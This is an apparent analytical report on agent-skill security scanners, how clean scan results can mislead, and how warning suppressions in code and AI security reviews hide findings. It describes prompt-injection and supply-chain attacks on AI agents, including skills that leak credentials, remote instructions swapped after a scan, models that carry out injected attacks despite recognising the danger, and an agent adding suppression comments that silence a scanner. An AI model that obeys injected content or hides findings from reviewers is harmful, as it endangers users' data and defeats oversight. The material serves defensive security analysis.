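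A user could accidentally run something close to the static-only configuration. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the documentation for the tool's public version, explains that SkillSpector runs without its language model unless the user configures one. It also includes sample output for a deliberately malicious skill from the security firm Trail of Bits. The skill is described as a spreadsheet summariser, but it also prints every environment variable, and these often contain passwords and keys. In the sample, SkillSpector recommends caution, while Cisco's scanner rates the skill "SAFE" with no findings. The summary lists two completed scanners and no errors.

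SkillFortify had the opposite weakness. It caught over half of the malicious skills but also flagged almost half of the harmless ones. On a subset drawn from three of the collections, it flagged 25.3% of malicious skills and 49.9% of harmless ones. About 61% of all skills in that subset were malicious, compared with about 70% of those that SkillFortify passed, so relying on a clean result was worse than having no scan. One of the three collections came from SkillFortify's own benchmark. Without that collection, the scanner flagged 16.7% of malicious skills and 59.8% of harmless ones.

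On the same subset, Cisco caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector caught none, with false-positive rates of 1.1% and 0.55%, respectively. Most of the subset's malicious skills came from a single collection, so these rates may reflect that collection as much as the scanners.

### Several clean results as evidence

Clean results from several scanners should be more convincing than one, but how much more depends on whether the scanners' errors are independent. Suppose that 10% of skills are harmful, and that each of three scanners passes 40% of harmful skills and 90% of harmless ones. A skill that passes one scanner has a 4.7% chance of being harmful. Passing all three lowers that chance to about 1% if the scanners' errors are independent, but leaves it at 4.7% if they all run essentially the same checks.

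Xiong and Zhang's figures suggest that the three scanners on ClawHub tended to miss the same skills. About 35% of the skills that merited a flag got past all three, compared with the roughly 23% expected if the scanners had missed skills independently. This may be because some problems are hard to detect for any program that only reads the package. The pool is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

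Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, examined the contents of scanner reports for 386 skills listed on both ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh. Each skill had reports from four scanners: SkillSpector, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket and Gen Agent Trust Hub. The study left out VirusTotal and ClawHub's static analysis, whose results hardly varied in the sample.

One of these skills, *voice-message*, tells an agent to generate an audio message and send it through Feishu, a workplace messaging service also known as Lark. To do this, the agent runs a script and includes an access token in the command. The token works like a password, and text in a command can end up in logs or be visible to other programs. The four scanners responded as follows:

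- Snyk reported a high-severity problem with the handling of credentials and recommended blocking the skill.
- SkillSpector reported that the skill lacked warnings for users, rated this as medium severity and passed the skill.
- Socket and Agent Trust Hub passed the skill and reported no problem with credentials.

Three scanners passed the skill and Snyk failed it, but the three passes are not equally informative. SkillSpector raised a concern, though a different one from Snyk's. Socket's reports described a recognisable method of attack for only three of the 386 skills, so a user learns very little from the lack of a warning about any particular skill. Agent Trust Hub's reports described one for about 250 skills, so its not mentioning the token is somewhat more informative.

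The example doesn't prove that the three scanners were wrong. The skill needs some way to use the token, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether anyone could have stolen it. Snyk may have been too cautious. To settle the question, a user has to look at how the skill handles the token, because the number of passes doesn't show that.

Such splits were common. Gao and colleagues counted each method of attack once per skill, which gave 773 combinations of skill and method across the four scanners' reports. In 79.9% of cases, only one scanner reported the combination. That figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because scanners sometimes use different categories for the same problem. In a separate set of malicious skills, two scanners both flagged a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it, but Gao and colleagues' scheme classified one finding as dependency manipulation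 and the other as code execution.

Gao and colleagues warn that scanners with a similar focus may share the same blind spots, so their agreement on low risk doesn't prove that a skill is safe. Scanners with completely different specialties can't confirm one another's results. If only Snyk checks how a skill handles tokens, clean results from ten other scanners aren't evidence that it handles them safely.

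The earlier version of ClawHub's guide included the line "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean." This agreement sounds stronger than it is, because the vendors' antivirus engines do broadly similar work. OpenClaw itself had warned in February that a skill using ordinary language to make an agent do something malicious "won't trigger a virus signature". For such a skill, all 62 results could be correct about malware without showing that the skill is safe. None of these four studies examined how users read such a line.

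### The case for layered scanning

OpenClaw and Koc and colleagues reasonably answer much of this by arguing that ClawHub layers its scanners because they specialise. VirusTotal looks for malware, static analysis for dangerous code, and SkillSpector for excessive or undisclosed authority. Scanners that all flagged the same skills would be redundant, so low overlap may mean that each one contributes something.

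This explains the disagreement well. It would be unfair to call SkillSpector broken for missing malware in a bundled file, or VirusTotal for ignoring a skill with too many permissions. The argument also supports Koc and colleagues' main recommendation, that no registry should let a single scanner decide whether to allow a skill.

Even together, specialized scanners leave gaps where a problem falls outside all of their specialties, such as a skill's behavior when it runs or content it fetches after the scan. Scanners can also fail together for a simple technical reason. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill that got past both ClawScan and VirusTotal because its author had inflated its file size.

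Xiong and Zhang's 24.16% is the most direct evidence of a gap because it concerns skills that every layer had passed. One could argue, though, that users rely on ClawScan's verdict, which does more than add up the scanner results. In Koc and colleagues' data, ClawScan labelled as suspicious or malicious about 17% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Some of the skills that Xiong and Zhang's reviewers would have flagged may therefore have carried a warning anyway, but their paper doesn't report ClawScan's final verdict separately, so it's unclear how many.

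The defence needs a comparison of ClawScan's verdicts with human judgments, ideally repeated with each scanner removed in turn. OpenClaw's documentation for ClawScan says the Koc paper "found" that several scanners plus a judging model work better than any single scanner. The paper makes no such comparison. It measures how often the scanners disagree and argues for layers on that basis. The claim may still be true, and OpenClaw can test it, since the maintainers already check proposed changes to ClawHub's scanning setup against a public benchmark of labelled skills.

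## skills.sh: code that a skill fetches after it has been scanned

ClawHub hosts the skills it lists. skills.sh, a registry from the software company Vercel, lists skills that their authors keep on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The skills.sh installer downloads them from GitHub, so the files a user installs may differ from the ones a scanner read. A skill may also fetch more code or text when it runs.

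### What a passing page shows

Vercel launched skills.sh in January 2026 and added security reports from Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk the next month. The site lists the three companies' results on one page. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the installer shows the results before it adds a skill, and the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and leaderboard.

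Each company reaches its own verdict. Gen (2026) announced four ratings for its reports: Safe, Low Risk, High Risk and Critical Risk. The audit pages also show a one-word result, such as "Pass", "Warn" or "Fail".

A skill can pass an audit and still receive alarming labels. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *socket-scan* (2026), an audit dated 25 March, covers a skill that checks a project's dependencies with software from Socket. The page gives the result "Pass" and the risk level "SAFE". Five labels appear beside "SAFE", including "EXTERNAL_DOWNLOADS" and "DATA_EXFILTRATION", a term that usually means stealing data. According to the analysis below them, the skill downloads two programs from the npm registry and runs them. In one mode, it also uploads a list of the project's dependencies to Socket, which is a documented feature.

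These explanations are reasonable and informative, but a user who stops at "Pass" won't learn that the skill runs code from outside its package. The page gives the time of the analysis but no version number for the skill or the two programs, so even a careful reader can't tell whether they are about to run the code that was analyzed. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *audit* (2026), dated 9 October, has the same layout, with "SAFE" next to a label for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which outside text tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions.

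The same fact can also lead to opposite verdicts. The *socket-scan* skill contains an access token that Socket provides for public demonstrations. Gen Agent Trust Hub mentioned the token and passed the skill. Snyk's *socket-inspect* (2026), a same-day audit of a related skill, gave a "Fail" with that token as its only high-severity finding. Snyk acknowledged that the documentation describes the token as public and limited in permissions, but noted that it still works.

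### From the scan to the running code

The skill *security-scanning-security-dependencies* helps an agent look for vulnerable dependencies in a software project. Gen Agent Trust Hub and Snyk both audited it on 14 April 2026. The table shows what an audit of the skill's package could and could not establish about the material involved when an agent later uses the skill.

| Material | What a scan of the package can establish | What it cannot establish |
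|---|---|---|
| Packaged files | What the instructions and scripts contain, if the scanner reads them all | How an agent will carry out the instructions |
| Linked repository | Where the scanned files came from | Whether the installer will fetch the same files later |
| Packages installed at run time | Which packages the skill names, and whether it fixes their versions | What a version released later will contain |
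| Web content the agent reads | Which addresses the skill names | What those addresses will return when the agent visits them |

A scan is most reliable for the packaged files. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *security-scanning-security-dependencies* (2026) found Python code that runs several standard security tools and passes arguments to them in a way that helps prevent an attacker from adding commands. But Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* reported in June 2026 that scanners, including the three on skills.sh, rated test skills as safe when the harmful content was in files the scanners did not analyse.

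#### The linked repository

The installer downloads whatever is on GitHub at the time of installation. The author may have edited the skill since the audit, or someone else may have taken over its address. When a GitHub user changes their account name, GitHub redirects old links to the new name. In some cases, another person can then register the old name and create a repository with the same title, and the installer will download that repository.

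*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills exposed to this kind of takeover, 77 of them on skills.sh. The median number of downloads was 25, although one skill had 2,032. The researchers registered the vulnerable account names themselves to keep attackers from taking them.

Snyk's *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) promises a scan whenever someone installs a skill with Vercel's installer, and further checks as Snyk's detection methods improve. If this works as described, it should catch many harmful edits to a skill's own files, but it helps much less with code the skill downloads afterwards.

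#### Packages installed at run time

The audited skill tells the agent to install govulncheck, a tool that finds known vulnerabilities in programs written in Go. The command ends in `@latest`, so the agent gets whichever version is newest when the command runs, as in SafeDep's halo4 example.

Attackers have used this kind of gap against a security tool. Trivy is a scanner that many software projects run through a GitHub action, a packaged step in a project's automated checks. A project can refer to the action by a version tag such as 0.34.2. Anyone with sufficient access to the action's repository can move the tag to different code, even though it looks permanent. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an attacker with stolen credentials did this on 19 March 2026, pointing 76 of the action's 77 version tags at malware that steals credentials.

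A scan of a skill that used one of those tags could have been correct on 18 March and dangerously out of date a day later. The skill's own files had not changed, so scanning it again would have helped only if the scanner also followed the tag and read the new code. OSV advises projects to refer to an action by its full commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code. This would have kept the action's code the same, although an action may still download other programs when it runs.

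#### Web content that the agent reads

Agents also take in text and data from the web that can affect what they do next. Snyk's *data-capture-sdk* (2026) describes a skill for choosing software from the company Scandit. The skill fetches two files from GitHub that list products and features, and the agent bases its recommendations on them. Anyone who edits those files can therefore change the agent's advice without changing the skill.

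That example is fairly harmless, but outside content can do more damage. In *SkillSecurer*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) tested five popular skills that their own scanner had flagged. They left the installed skills unchanged and put attacks in material the skills were designed to read, such as support tickets, proposed code changes and web pages. They ran each skill with six language models, and the attacks worked in 13 of the 30 combinations. In some cases the model recognised the danger and carried out the attack anyway.

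This result shows that an attacker may not need to change a skill, or any package it installs, to make an agent do harm. It doesn't estimate how often skills in general would fail, because the sample included only skills with suspected weaknesses.

AIR's test skill relied on the same gap. It passed its scans, and AIR then changed the instructions it linked to. AIR estimates that the skill reached 26,000 agents, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026).

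### Snyk's warning about unverifiable dependencies

Snyk's warning W012, "Unverifiable external dependency detected", covers skills that fetch instructions or code from outside when they run. The *Issue Code Reference* from Invariant Labs, which Snyk later acquired, explains that the outside source can change the agent's behaviour without any update to the skill.

W012 reports a coverage gap as a finding. The scanner has not established that the outside code is harmful, and may not have read it at all. Without W012, a skill with no other findings would get a clean result, even if most of the code it runs came from elsewhere. W012 changes that result to "Warn", and the report usually names the command or address involved.

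Snyk's *security-scanning-security-dependencies* (2026) gave the skill a W012 for installing govulncheck. Gen Agent Trust Hub had also noticed that the skill installs outside tools, but called these downloads "standard for the skill's intended purpose" and rated it "SAFE". That purpose, finding vulnerabilities, is a good reason to expect the download but a weaker reason to trust every later version of the downloaded program, as the attack on Trivy shows.

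Gen Agent Trust Hub's *detecting-security-vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the same reasoning. It reduces the severity of the finding about outside packages to "LOW" because running those packages is the skill's main function. By that logic, the more a skill depends on outside code to do its job, the less severe its downloads are rated.

#### The wording of the warning

Snyk is more open about what the scan left out, but its wording overstates the risk. Under the title about an unverifiable dependency, its report on govulncheck includes the line "Potentially malicious external URL detected (high risk: 0.90)." The URL belongs to the Go project itself. The number may measure how confident the scanner is that the rule applies, but Snyk doesn't explain it in the report, and a reader could easily take it as a 90% chance that govulncheck is malicious.

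The scores also barely distinguish well-known tools from obscure ones. Two different skills named *security-scan* both scored 0.90. The skill audited in Snyk's *security-scan* (2026), dated 19 June, installs gosec, an ordinary security checker for Go programs. The skill audited in Snyk's *security-scan* (2026), dated 16 June, runs a package called ecc-agentshield, whose code is in what appears to be a personal GitHub account.

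Snyk's *coding* (2026) reports an even higher score, 1.00, for a skill that tells an agent to start sessions that copy code from GitHub. The two addresses in the report, including `github.com/org/repo`, look like placeholders that a user would replace with a real project. A warning is sensible because the agent may run whatever it copies. But the scanner could not have identified the project in advance, so a score of 1.00 for a "potentially malicious" address gives the user almost no information about the actual code.

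Snyk competes with some of the companies whose tools it warns about, including Socket, but its warnings don't seem to single out rivals. Snyk's *vulnerability-scanning* (2026) gave a W012 to a skill whose automated checks used both Trivy's action and one of Snyk's own. Snyk's *dependency-vulnerability-scanner* (2026) lists the command that installs Snyk's tool among the reasons for a related warning, W011, which covers untrusted third-party content.

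The report that named Trivy's action dates from 5 March, two weeks before the attack. Snyk did not predict the attack, but its warning identified a dependency on code that someone else could change, and the attacker soon changed other copies of that code. The skill used the action's main branch rather than one of the version tags that the attacker moved, so this does not show that its users were harmed.

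#### How common the warning is

Mecca and colleagues collected the audits of 954 popular skills on skills.sh in July 2026. Snyk had flagged 326 of them, Gen Agent Trust Hub 68, and Socket 58. Snyk's warning W012 appeared on 116 skills (12%) and W011 on 263 (28%). Without these two warnings, Snyk would have flagged only 61.

Snyk (2026) had reported much lower rates in February. It found unverifiable dependencies in 2% of the top 100 skills on skills.sh and 2.9% of skills on ClawHub, but in 21% of skills that its reviewers confirmed as malicious. The samples differ, and Snyk may have changed the rule since, so the figures don't prove that such dependencies became more common.

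The W012 warning is weaker evidence that a skill is malicious when it also appears on many harmless skills. If 2% of skills are malicious and W012 appears on 21% of those and 2.9% of the rest, a skill with the warning has about a 13% chance of being malicious. If it appears on 12% of the rest, that chance falls to about 3.4%. Users would then see the warning on about one skill in eight, which would give them some reason to take it less seriously. In both cases, 79% of malicious skills don't carry the warning, so its absence is only weak evidence that a skill is safe.

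Mecca and colleagues call the audits on skills.sh "overly broad" and argue that W011 and W012 do not by themselves establish a weakness. Their criticism is fair but limited, and they are promoting a competing scanner. That scanner examines a snapshot of the skill, and their study explicitly excludes changes to remote content after a scan. W012 concerns those changes, so the study can't show that it is unnecessary.

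Alert fatigue is a real risk, but none of these sources tested whether users ignore W012. Snyk's severity levels offer some protection, since a user who skips every "Warn" may still stop at a "Fail". The warning would be more useful if it distinguished packages with a fixed version from those that change with each release, and stated that the scanner had not examined the package. It could then suggest malice only when there was some evidence of it.

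Hiding the warning altogether would be worse. Invariant Labs uses the code X002 for agent tools on an allowlist, and says such a tool "will now show in green even if issues are detected". The code concerns tools rather than skills, but another user would be unable to tell from a green result that somebody had accepted a problem.

### When the surrounding project explains a finding

Missing context can also produce false alarms, because the project around a skill may explain behaviour that looks suspicious on its own. Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) gives an extreme example. A scanner called Skill Defender passed a harmful test skill that Snyk had written, then reported 20 problems in its own files, because those files listed the attack patterns it searches for. Snyk sells a rival scanner and chose the test, so the example is weak evidence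 of how such scanners perform in general.

Holzbauer and colleagues studied false alarms on a much larger scale. They collected 238,180 different skills from three registries and GitHub. For 27,111 skills on skills.sh, they had results from five scanners: the three the site uses, Cisco's Skill Scanner, and an analyser they built with the language model GPT-5.3.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
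|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, and in 72% of those cases only one did. All five flagged only 33 skills, which is few even allowing for their different thresholds. Socket flagged the smallest share of skills across skills.sh, 3.8%, and at that rate it would flag about 1,000 in a group this size. But 33 is more than chance would explain, because five scanners flagging skills independently at their site-wide rates would probably not have agreed on even one.

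Snyk's rate in this study was 7.7%, below the 34% that Mecca and colleagues found among popular skills in July. The two studies used different samples from different dates, and they may also have treated "Warn" results differently.

#### Reading the repository

Holzbauer and colleagues then randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of skills and GitHub repositories containing them, using only skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 analyser had rated as a serious risk. They managed to download the repository for 2,887 of the pairs. A language model compared each skill with the project's documentation and code, and judged whether the repository itself looked malicious. The researchers also scored each repository's age, activity and popularity.

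Only 15 of the flagged pairs examined, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. In about 72% of the pairs examined, the skill's subject matched the repository's at least moderately well. Analyzing the full sample cost about $24, so a registry could afford to do something similar routinely.

The result is good evidence that many of the findings had an innocent explanation, but 0.52% is probably too low. The model read at most three files per repository besides the documentation, and at most 100 lines of each, to limit costs. This second check was therefore also a partial scan, and it could clear a skill without reading the code that mattered.

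The definition of "suspicious" was also narrow. In the 15 remaining cases, the skill matched its repository and the repository looked suspicious. A harmful skill added to an otherwise respectable project might not meet that definition. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also write documentation that makes a harmful skill look normal.

To check the study's conclusion, two researchers reviewed 20 of the flagged repositories. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both reviewers judged the other 18 harmless. With only 18 reviewed, the true share of harmful repositories could still be as high as about 15%. The study also didn't test the method on skills known to be malicious, so it measures how many alarms the extra context removed, but not how many of those alarms were correct.

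A skill's repository does not contain everything the skill will run. When the attacker substituted code in Trivy's action in March, a reviewer who read every file in a project using that action would not have seen the new code, because it was in Trivy's repository.

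## Suppressed warnings in Python and Java projects

OpenClaw's suppressions are new, but programmers have suppressed warnings in ordinary code for decades. They often do it with comments in the code, so anyone can count the suppressions in a public project and check what they hide. Two large studies have done this, one mainly in Python and the other in Java.

### How far a suppression reaches

Bandit is a security scanner for Python. The documentation for Bandit gives this example of a suppression:

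```python
self.process = subprocess.Popen('/bin/echo', shell=True)  # nosec
```

The line starts a program through the command shell. Bandit would normally report it, because a shell will run extra commands if an outsider can insert them into the command text. Here the text is fixed, so the line is harmless, and the comment `# nosec` stops Bandit from reporting it.

Suppose a developer later changes `'/bin/echo'` to `'/bin/echo ' + message` so that the program repeats a user's message. A user could then send a message containing a second command, and the shell would run it. Bandit would still report nothing, because the old comment is still at the end of the line.

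Bandit also lets developers suppress only specific tests on a line, so other problems there still appear. That would help if the edit had introduced a different kind of problem, but here the same test covers both versions of the line.

Other suppressions cover much more than a line:

| Position of the suppression | Later code whose warnings it can hide |
|---|---|
| End of a line | Edits to that line |
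| In a function or class | Anything added to that function or class |
| Top of a file | Anything added to the file |
| Project settings | Anything added to the project |

Java's standard way to suppress a warning, the `@SuppressWarnings` annotation, covers a whole class, method or variable declaration, even if the warning concerns one line. For that reason, OpenJDK's *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression*, a specification from the project that develops Java, calls these annotations "very blunt instruments".

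### Suppressions that hide nothing

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, started with 281 popular Python projects and kept the 46 that clearly used Pylint, a tool that reports likely errors and departures from coding conventions. They found 7,357 suppressions in about 6.7 million lines of code, or 1.1 per thousand lines. Fourteen projects had no suppressions, while one, salt, had 3,200. The count excludes warnings that 26 of the 46 projects turned off in their settings.

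The researchers then examined ten of the projects, whose latest versions contained 1,873 suppressions. To match suppressions with warnings, they used a Pylint option that prints every suppressed warning and the line of the suppression responsible. They classed a suppression as useless if it matched no warning.

By this test, 952 of the 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) were useless. Another 45% hid exactly one warning, and the maximum was 24. Every project had some useless suppressions, but the share ranged from 3 of 104 in kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf.

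A suppression can become useless when somebody fixes the problem and forgets to remove the comment. In an example from the paper, a developer names a class `code_reader`, which breaks Python's naming conventions, and suppresses the warning. Someone later renames the class `CodeReader` but leaves the comment in place. Changes to the tool can also make a suppression useless. Pylint's developers renamed a check called "broad-except", and Hu and colleagues attribute 99 of the useless suppressions to projects that still used the old name.

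Suppressions also tended to accumulate. The project buildbot began with none and ended with 157. Large drops often happened because developers deleted code for other reasons. For example, dgl went from 530 suppressions to 230 after its developers removed 199 files. Some suppressions added to yapf in April 2015 were still there in August 2023.

A useless suppression hides no warnings today, so it doesn't make a clean result less accurate, but it may start to hide one after a later change.

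### Suppressions that hide more than their authors saw

Hu and colleagues looked for such changes by following suppressions through up to 1,000 consecutive versions of each project. Whenever a developer changed a file, the researchers compared how many warnings each suppression in it hid before and after. If the number rose, the suppression might be hiding a problem that nobody had decided to accept.

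Suppressions in 59 of 1,537 suppression histories (3.8%) hid at least 184 additional warnings. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses any case where one hidden warning disappears as another takes its place.

In one test file, a comment on line 15 turned off Pylint's "protected access" warnings, which appear when code uses a part of another component marked as internal. At first the comment hid three warnings, all about `_get_predator_result_item`. Developers later added code that used a different internal item, `_monorail_issue`, and the comment hid 56 more warnings. The nearest of these was 264 lines below the comment, so a developer working on the new code could easily have been unaware of the warnings.

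Six of the 59 suppressions had been useless before they began to hide new warnings. One was a comment that turned off warnings about mismatched arguments in a class that handles web requests. It hid nothing until a developer changed the library class that the request handler was built on. That edit, 29 lines above the comment, created a mismatch, and the comment hid the resulting warning.

Suppressions covering a whole file accounted for 34 of the 59 cases, although they made up only about 6% of the suppressions in the projects' latest versions. Single-line suppressions made up 55% of the total but accounted for only four cases. In 36 cases, one person added the suppression and another made the change that triggered the extra warnings. The average gap between the two changes was 231 days.

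Hu and colleagues are right to call these suppressions only "potentially unintended". Tests often use internal parts of a program on purpose, and the developer who put the comment at the top of that test file may have wanted it to cover future tests too. The counts show that the suppressions hid new warnings, but not that anyone would have acted on them.

### Why developers suppress warnings

Suppressing warnings would do little harm if nearly all the suppressed ones were false alarms. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) tested this idea on 1,425 Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, tools that search compiled Java programs for likely bugs.

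Developers can suppress these tools' warnings with annotations in the code or with rules listed in a separate filter file. Filter files appeared in 168 projects and annotations in 91, with 20 projects using both. One rule can cover many kinds of warning, so Liargkovas and colleagues split each rule into one entry per kind. This gave 8,298 entries from filter files and 2,943 from annotations. Most filter entries applied to a particular class or method. Only about 11% applied to a whole project, although the researchers had expected most to do so.

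Two of the researchers then examined samples of 368 filter entries and 340 annotation entries, together with the code concerned, and gave each one a reason:

| Reason for the suppression | Filter files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: the reported problem did not exist | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong tool assumption: the pattern existed but did not matter in this code | 40% | 34% |
| The warning concerned test code | 7% | 16% |
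| The code was outside the proper scope of the analysis, such as generated files | 21% | 11% |
| Correct warning, easy to fix | 14% | 28% |
| Correct warning, hard to fix | 13% | 6% |

The last two rows matter most for anyone relying on a clean result. The researchers judged that 27% of the filter entries and 34% of the annotations hid a correct warning that the developers had chosen not to address. False positives were rare, at between 4% and 5% according to the counts in both samples, although the paper's discussion gives 13% at one point.

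Hu and colleagues found a much larger share of false positives, 34.4%. They collected reasons for 206 suppressed warnings in the Python projects from commit messages, the code and replies from 11 developers. They also looked at 46 student projects, in which teams built Android apps in Java with a JavaScript server. The students had to fix the warnings from several checking tools or justify leaving them. Sixteen projects had no warnings left, and the other 30 supplied 240. Hu and colleagues treated the justified warnings as suppressed, although the students had not necessarily hidden them.

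#### Why the two figures differ

Much of the gap may come from how the studies define false positives. One tool in the student projects treated tests written with the Espresso framework as ordinary JUnit tests and produced warnings that didn't apply. Hu and colleagues counted these as false positives. Liargkovas and colleagues might have called them wrong tool assumptions, a label they used when, for example, FindBugs correctly reported that a class lacked a method it didn't need. Adding their wrong assumptions to their false positives gives 45% for filter files and 38% for annotations, which is a little above Hu and colleagues' figure.

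The samples also differ. One tool's failure to handle two common JavaScript keywords caused 51 of the 158 false positives in Hu and colleagues' data. The students also had an incentive to fix every warning that wasn't "truly unuseful", so false alarms were more likely to remain. But the students can't explain the whole difference, because false positives accounted for 31% of the reasons in the Python projects alone.

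Some of the remaining difference may come from the tools. FindBugs analyses compiled Java, in which most variables have declared types. Pylint often has to infer what a Python variable contains and can easily get it wrong. The studies also used different methods. Hu and colleagues counted warnings and often had the developers' own explanations, while Liargkovas and colleagues counted suppression entries and judged them from the code. A developer may call a warning a false alarm when an outsider would call it a problem left for later.

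By either figure, most suppressed warnings were not strictly false positives, but many were still harmless. A user therefore needs to examine a suppressed finding before treating it as a tool error or a real defect.

### How few of these warnings concern security

Only 39 of the 7,357 Python suppressions, or 0.5%, concerned security vulnerabilities. Coding conventions accounted for 35.5%, and runtime errors and bugs for 10.4%. The low security count is expected because Pylint mainly checks general code quality. The 184 warnings that old suppressions hid are therefore not a count of vulnerabilities, and the finding that half of all suppressions are useless may not hold for suppressions of security warnings.

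In the Java study, security warnings made up 4% of the filter entries. Liargkovas and colleagues call the low rate of suppression promising and suggest that developers take security warnings more seriously than others, but the counts don't show this. Developers can't suppress warnings that their tools never produce, and Find Security Bugs, a plug-in that adds 141 security checks, appeared in only about 3% of the projects with filter files. The study doesn't measure the share of all security warnings that developers suppressed, which would be more useful.

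A reader could also mistake the "malicious code" category in FindBugs for a count of malware. The category accounted for 15% of the annotation entries, but it mostly covers code that lets other code change its internal data.

Neither study checked whether any suppressed warning pointed to a flaw that an attacker could use. To find out, researchers could run a security scanner twice on the same projects, once normally and once with suppressions ignored, and have people review the warnings that appear only in the second run. Some scanners already support this, including Semgrep, which searches code for risky patterns and has an option to ignore its own suppression comments.

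Not every tool built on Semgrep uses that option. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a Cisco tool, ai-deep-sast, that flags a line that runs input data as code. If the line ends with `# nosemgrep`, the tool doesn't flag it, and its reports don't mention the suppression or count suppressed findings. Anyone who can edit the code, including an AI agent, can add that comment. Bandit's report, by contrast, includes a count of the lines it skipped because of `# nosec`.

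### Finding suppressions that are no longer needed

Pylint can report useless suppressions, but only if the user turns the check on. Hu and colleagues knew of no other analyser with this feature. Most compilers and checkers produce no message whether a suppression hides a warning or has no effect.

OpenJDK's *JDK 8344159*, a proposal to have the Java compiler check for unnecessary warning suppressions, describes suppressions as "very sticky". Developers rarely remove them because doing so safely requires a tedious audit. The compiler already has the information needed to do that audit.

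Under the resulting specification, a suppression is unnecessary if removing it would produce no new warning, assuming that the relevant kind of warning is turned on. Without that assumption, every suppression in a project with all warnings turned off would appear unnecessary. The check would be off by default. It would report nothing in doubtful cases, because a false report could leave developers with no way to build their program without a warning.

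The OpenJDK project found more than 400 unnecessary suppressions in Java's own code. Archie Cobbs, the developer behind the proposal, first tried removing them by hand. In *RFR*, a message to the project's mailing list, Cobbs (2025) explains that the other developers accepted his changes but kept adding new suppressions. He concluded that a clean-up would last only if an unnecessary suppression made the build fail.

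OpenJDK approved the check's specification for Java 26, but in April 2026 developers were still discussing how the code would affect people who use more than one compiler. A suppression that does nothing in the standard compiler may hide a warning in Eclipse's, and the new check would flag it for removal. Cobbs replied that the developer could suppress the new warning as well. Meanwhile, one developer applied the unfinished code privately and used it to remove unnecessary suppressions that had reappeared in eight of OpenJDK's files.

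Debian's *javac*, the compiler manual packaged for Java 28, lists every warning category, and the new one is not among them. So although the check was approved, it seems not to have reached users.

Even a finished check for unnecessary suppressions would solve only part of the problem. Of the 59 suppressions that Hu and colleagues found hiding extra warnings, 53 had already been hiding at least one warning, so the check would have left them alone. Narrower suppressions would probably have helped more, because many of the 59 covered a whole file.

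### Reasons, expiry dates and protected checks

Some teams require a reason for every suppression. The engineering guide of a software team called Nest tells developers to name the exact Bandit test and add a short explanation, as in `# nosec B310: validated HTTPS issuer URL`. A later reader can then check whether the program still validates the URL. Google's guidance on warnings in Android code recommends a comment with a bug report number, so readers can check whether the problem is still open. However, developers can meet such a requirement with a vague phrase, so it works only if someone reads the reason during code review.

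An expiry date would bring a suppressed warning back even if nobody remembered it. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that tools show suppressed warnings again after a certain time. An average of 231 days passed between a suppression and the change that caused it to hide a new warning, so a one-year limit would often come too late to prevent the problem, but it would shorten the time that the new warning stayed hidden. But in a project like salt, with 3,200 suppressions, that limit would bring back about nine a day, and developers might start renewing them without looking.

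A stricter approach is to protect certain checks from suppression. Abramov (2025), in *Suppressions of Suppressions*, describes a rule at Facebook that reported any attempt to suppress a chosen set of other rules, and recommends this for checks whose suppression could bring down a website. A determined developer can suppress the protecting rule too, so Abramov suggests requiring a link to a ticket for each of these "double suppressions", or approval from a central team before the code goes in. OpenClaw makes one notice impossible to suppress, the one reporting that suppressions exist.

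Protecting warnings from suppression can also push developers towards broader suppressions. According to Debian's manual, annotations cannot silence several categories of Java compiler warning, including warnings about problems in compiled class files. A developer can still hide one such warning by turning off its category, but this hides every warning in that category for that run of the compiler.

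## Claude Code's security review and other AI that discards findings

In the Python and Java projects, people decided which warnings to hide and left a comment or filter rule that others could inspect. Some AI reviewers now discard findings themselves, before anyone sees them. Claude Code's security review works this way, and Anthropic publishes its prompt.

### What the security review leaves out

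The `/security-review` command in Claude Code reports on the changes a developer has made to a project. According to nikiforovall.blog (2026), the review takes a minute or two, and Anthropic's GitHub action runs the same analysis on pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes. The action posts each finding as a comment on the relevant line.

The review has three steps. First, a sub-task, which is a separate run of the model, reads the changes and lists possible vulnerabilities. Then another sub-task for each candidate checks whether it is a false positive and gives it a confidence score from 1 to 10. Finally, Claude drops every candidate that scored below 8. The prompt describes scores of 7 to 10 as "likely true vulnerability", so a finding that scores 7 is dropped even though it counts as likely real.

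The prompt also rules out many kinds of problem whatever their score. These are the main ones:

| What Claude should not report | Reason in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Problems that existed before the change | The review covers only new risks |
| Vulnerabilities from outdated third-party libraries | Projects manage these separately |
| Denial of service, missing rate limits, and exhausted memory or processor time | None |
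| Passwords and keys stored on disk | Other processes handle these |
| Missing hardening measures | Code need not follow every best practice |
| Problems in test files or in documentation, such as markdown files | None |
| User-controlled text in an AI system's prompt | Anthropic does not class this as a vulnerability |
| Attacks that require control of an environment variable | Attackers generally can't change these in a secure environment |
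| Missing permission checks in code that runs in the browser | The server has to make these checks |

Most of these rules would make sense to a security engineer. For instance, an attacker can alter anything in their own browser, so a permission check there protects very little. But some rules are too broad. According to the prompt, memory errors are impossible in the programming language Rust, but programmers can mark Rust code as "unsafe", and memory errors can occur there.

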